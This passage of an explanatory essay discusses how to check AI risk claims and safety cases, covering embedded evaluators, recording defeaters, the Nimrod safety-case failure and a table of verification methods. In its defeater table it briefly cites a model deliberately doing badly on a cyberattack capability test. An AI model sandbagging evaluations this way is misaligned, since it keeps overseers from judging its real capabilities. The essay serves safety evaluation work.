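Evaluators also need something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this can work yet, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved false and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have the evidence itself published,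 so that more people can argue about what it means. Each approach probably suits a different kind of number. An evaluator can verify a count or a benchmark score in private and report that it is correct, but a judgement, such as that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, improves through criticism from people who can see the reasons for it.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Companies are adopting parts of this voluntarily. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

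### Recording the objections to a safety case

An outside reviewer's objection to a safety case is useful only if someone writes it down and answers it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University sort such objections, or defeaters, into three kinds by the part of the argument they attack. The table applies them to the claim that a model scores too low to help criminals much with cyberattacks.

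| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Another team gets a much higher score from the same model |
| Undermining | The evidence | A broken test environment marked correct answers as failures |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The model deliberately did badly |

The team records each doubt, or defeater, looks for evidence that would eliminate it, and leaves it open if it finds none. Goodenough and colleagues express the result as a fraction such as 8|10, meaning that the team has eliminated eight of ten known doubts. This is not an 80% probability, because the two remaining doubts could be trivial or fatal. A team could also raise the fraction by adding easy objections and answering them.

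More elaborate ways of calculating confidence have similar problems. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published proposals for computing confidence in a safety argument. They found that the proposals usually included a worked example but no experiment, and that the techniques could give implausible results.

Some evidence supports the simpler idea of making people consider why they might be wrong. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) asked people general knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. Those who first wrote down a reason against their answer were less overconfident, while writing down a reason for it made no difference. But these were quiz questions, and no comparable experiment shows that AI safety cases with defeaters lead to safer decisions.

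A team that tracks defeaters also needs a rule about which open ones prevent approval, and somebody with the authority to enforce it, because recorded doubts do little good if nobody acts on them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the contractor had left about 40% of the identified hazards open, and that the independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

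### Which check for which number

| Practice | Cost | Suits | Can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's method | Experts' time and good seed questions | Quantities close to the experts' daily work | Whether skill on the seed questions carries over |
| Brier scores | Little work, but a wait for the outcome | Short-range probabilities | Extinction, or anything decades away |
| Sensitivity analysis | Computer time and access to the model | Modelled estimates | Assumptions that every version shares |
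| Sensitivity auditing | Weeks of critical reading | Models used to justify a policy | What the true value is |
| Review of private evidence | For METR's assessment, about half a person-year | Estimates based on company data | Whether readers would interpret the evidence the same way |
| Defeaters | Staff time, preferably with outsiders | Safety cases | Objections that nobody thought of |

The half person-year comes from Bot Mutiny's figure of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. This is a small cost for a company with billions in revenue, though few people have the skills to do the work. Keepin's kind of test takes very little work when the inputs are public, so it makes sense to try it before an expensive review.

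Forecasters can make a distant estimate easier to check by also giving a probability for each event they expect along the way. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade can't be scored in time to be useful, but if he added forecasts like these, people could start scoring them next year.
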